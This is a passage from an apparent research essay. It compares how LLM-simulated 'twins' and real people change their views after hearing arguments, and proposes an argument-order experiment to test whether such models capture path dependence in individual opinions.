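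The spread of the twins' changes was even further off, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points compared with 14.8 for people. Some people changed their minds substantially and some moved the other way, while nearly all the twins shifted slightly. People with extreme views also tended to move less than people with moderate ones, whereas twins with extreme views tended to move more. A designer relying on these twins would conclude that almost everybody's view of the policy is stable, and would overlook the people whose view depended on what they had just been thinking about.

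This study compares the average changes of people and twins, and the participants wrote the arguments themselves, so it doesn't show whether a twin can predict which argument would change the mind of the person it simulates. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026) makes predictions for individuals. A twin receives a participant's profile and up to seven messages they have already rated, and predicts their rating of a new one. But people can rate a message as very helpful without changing their minds.

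The proposals need a model that can predict, from detailed data about one person, how a particular argument will change that person's mind and how the result depends on what they heard earlier. Researchers don't appear to have tested this yet, though existing technology would be enough. They could add it to the experiment that would test Armstrong's lock-in, in which half the participants hear Long first and half hear Kurtz first. They would interview several hundred participants, have a model predict each person's verdict for both orders, and later compare the prediction for the order the person heard with their actual verdict.

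Each participant could test only one of the two predictions made about them. But across several hundred people, a model that captured path dependence should do better than one that predicted the same verdict for both orders. It should also have to beat a model given only the participants' demographic details, since Peng's twins barely did. Passing these tests would show that a model is faithful over a few months at most. Nobody can check a prediction about a century of reflection against a living person, so designers who rely on one would need other reasons to think that small errors fade.
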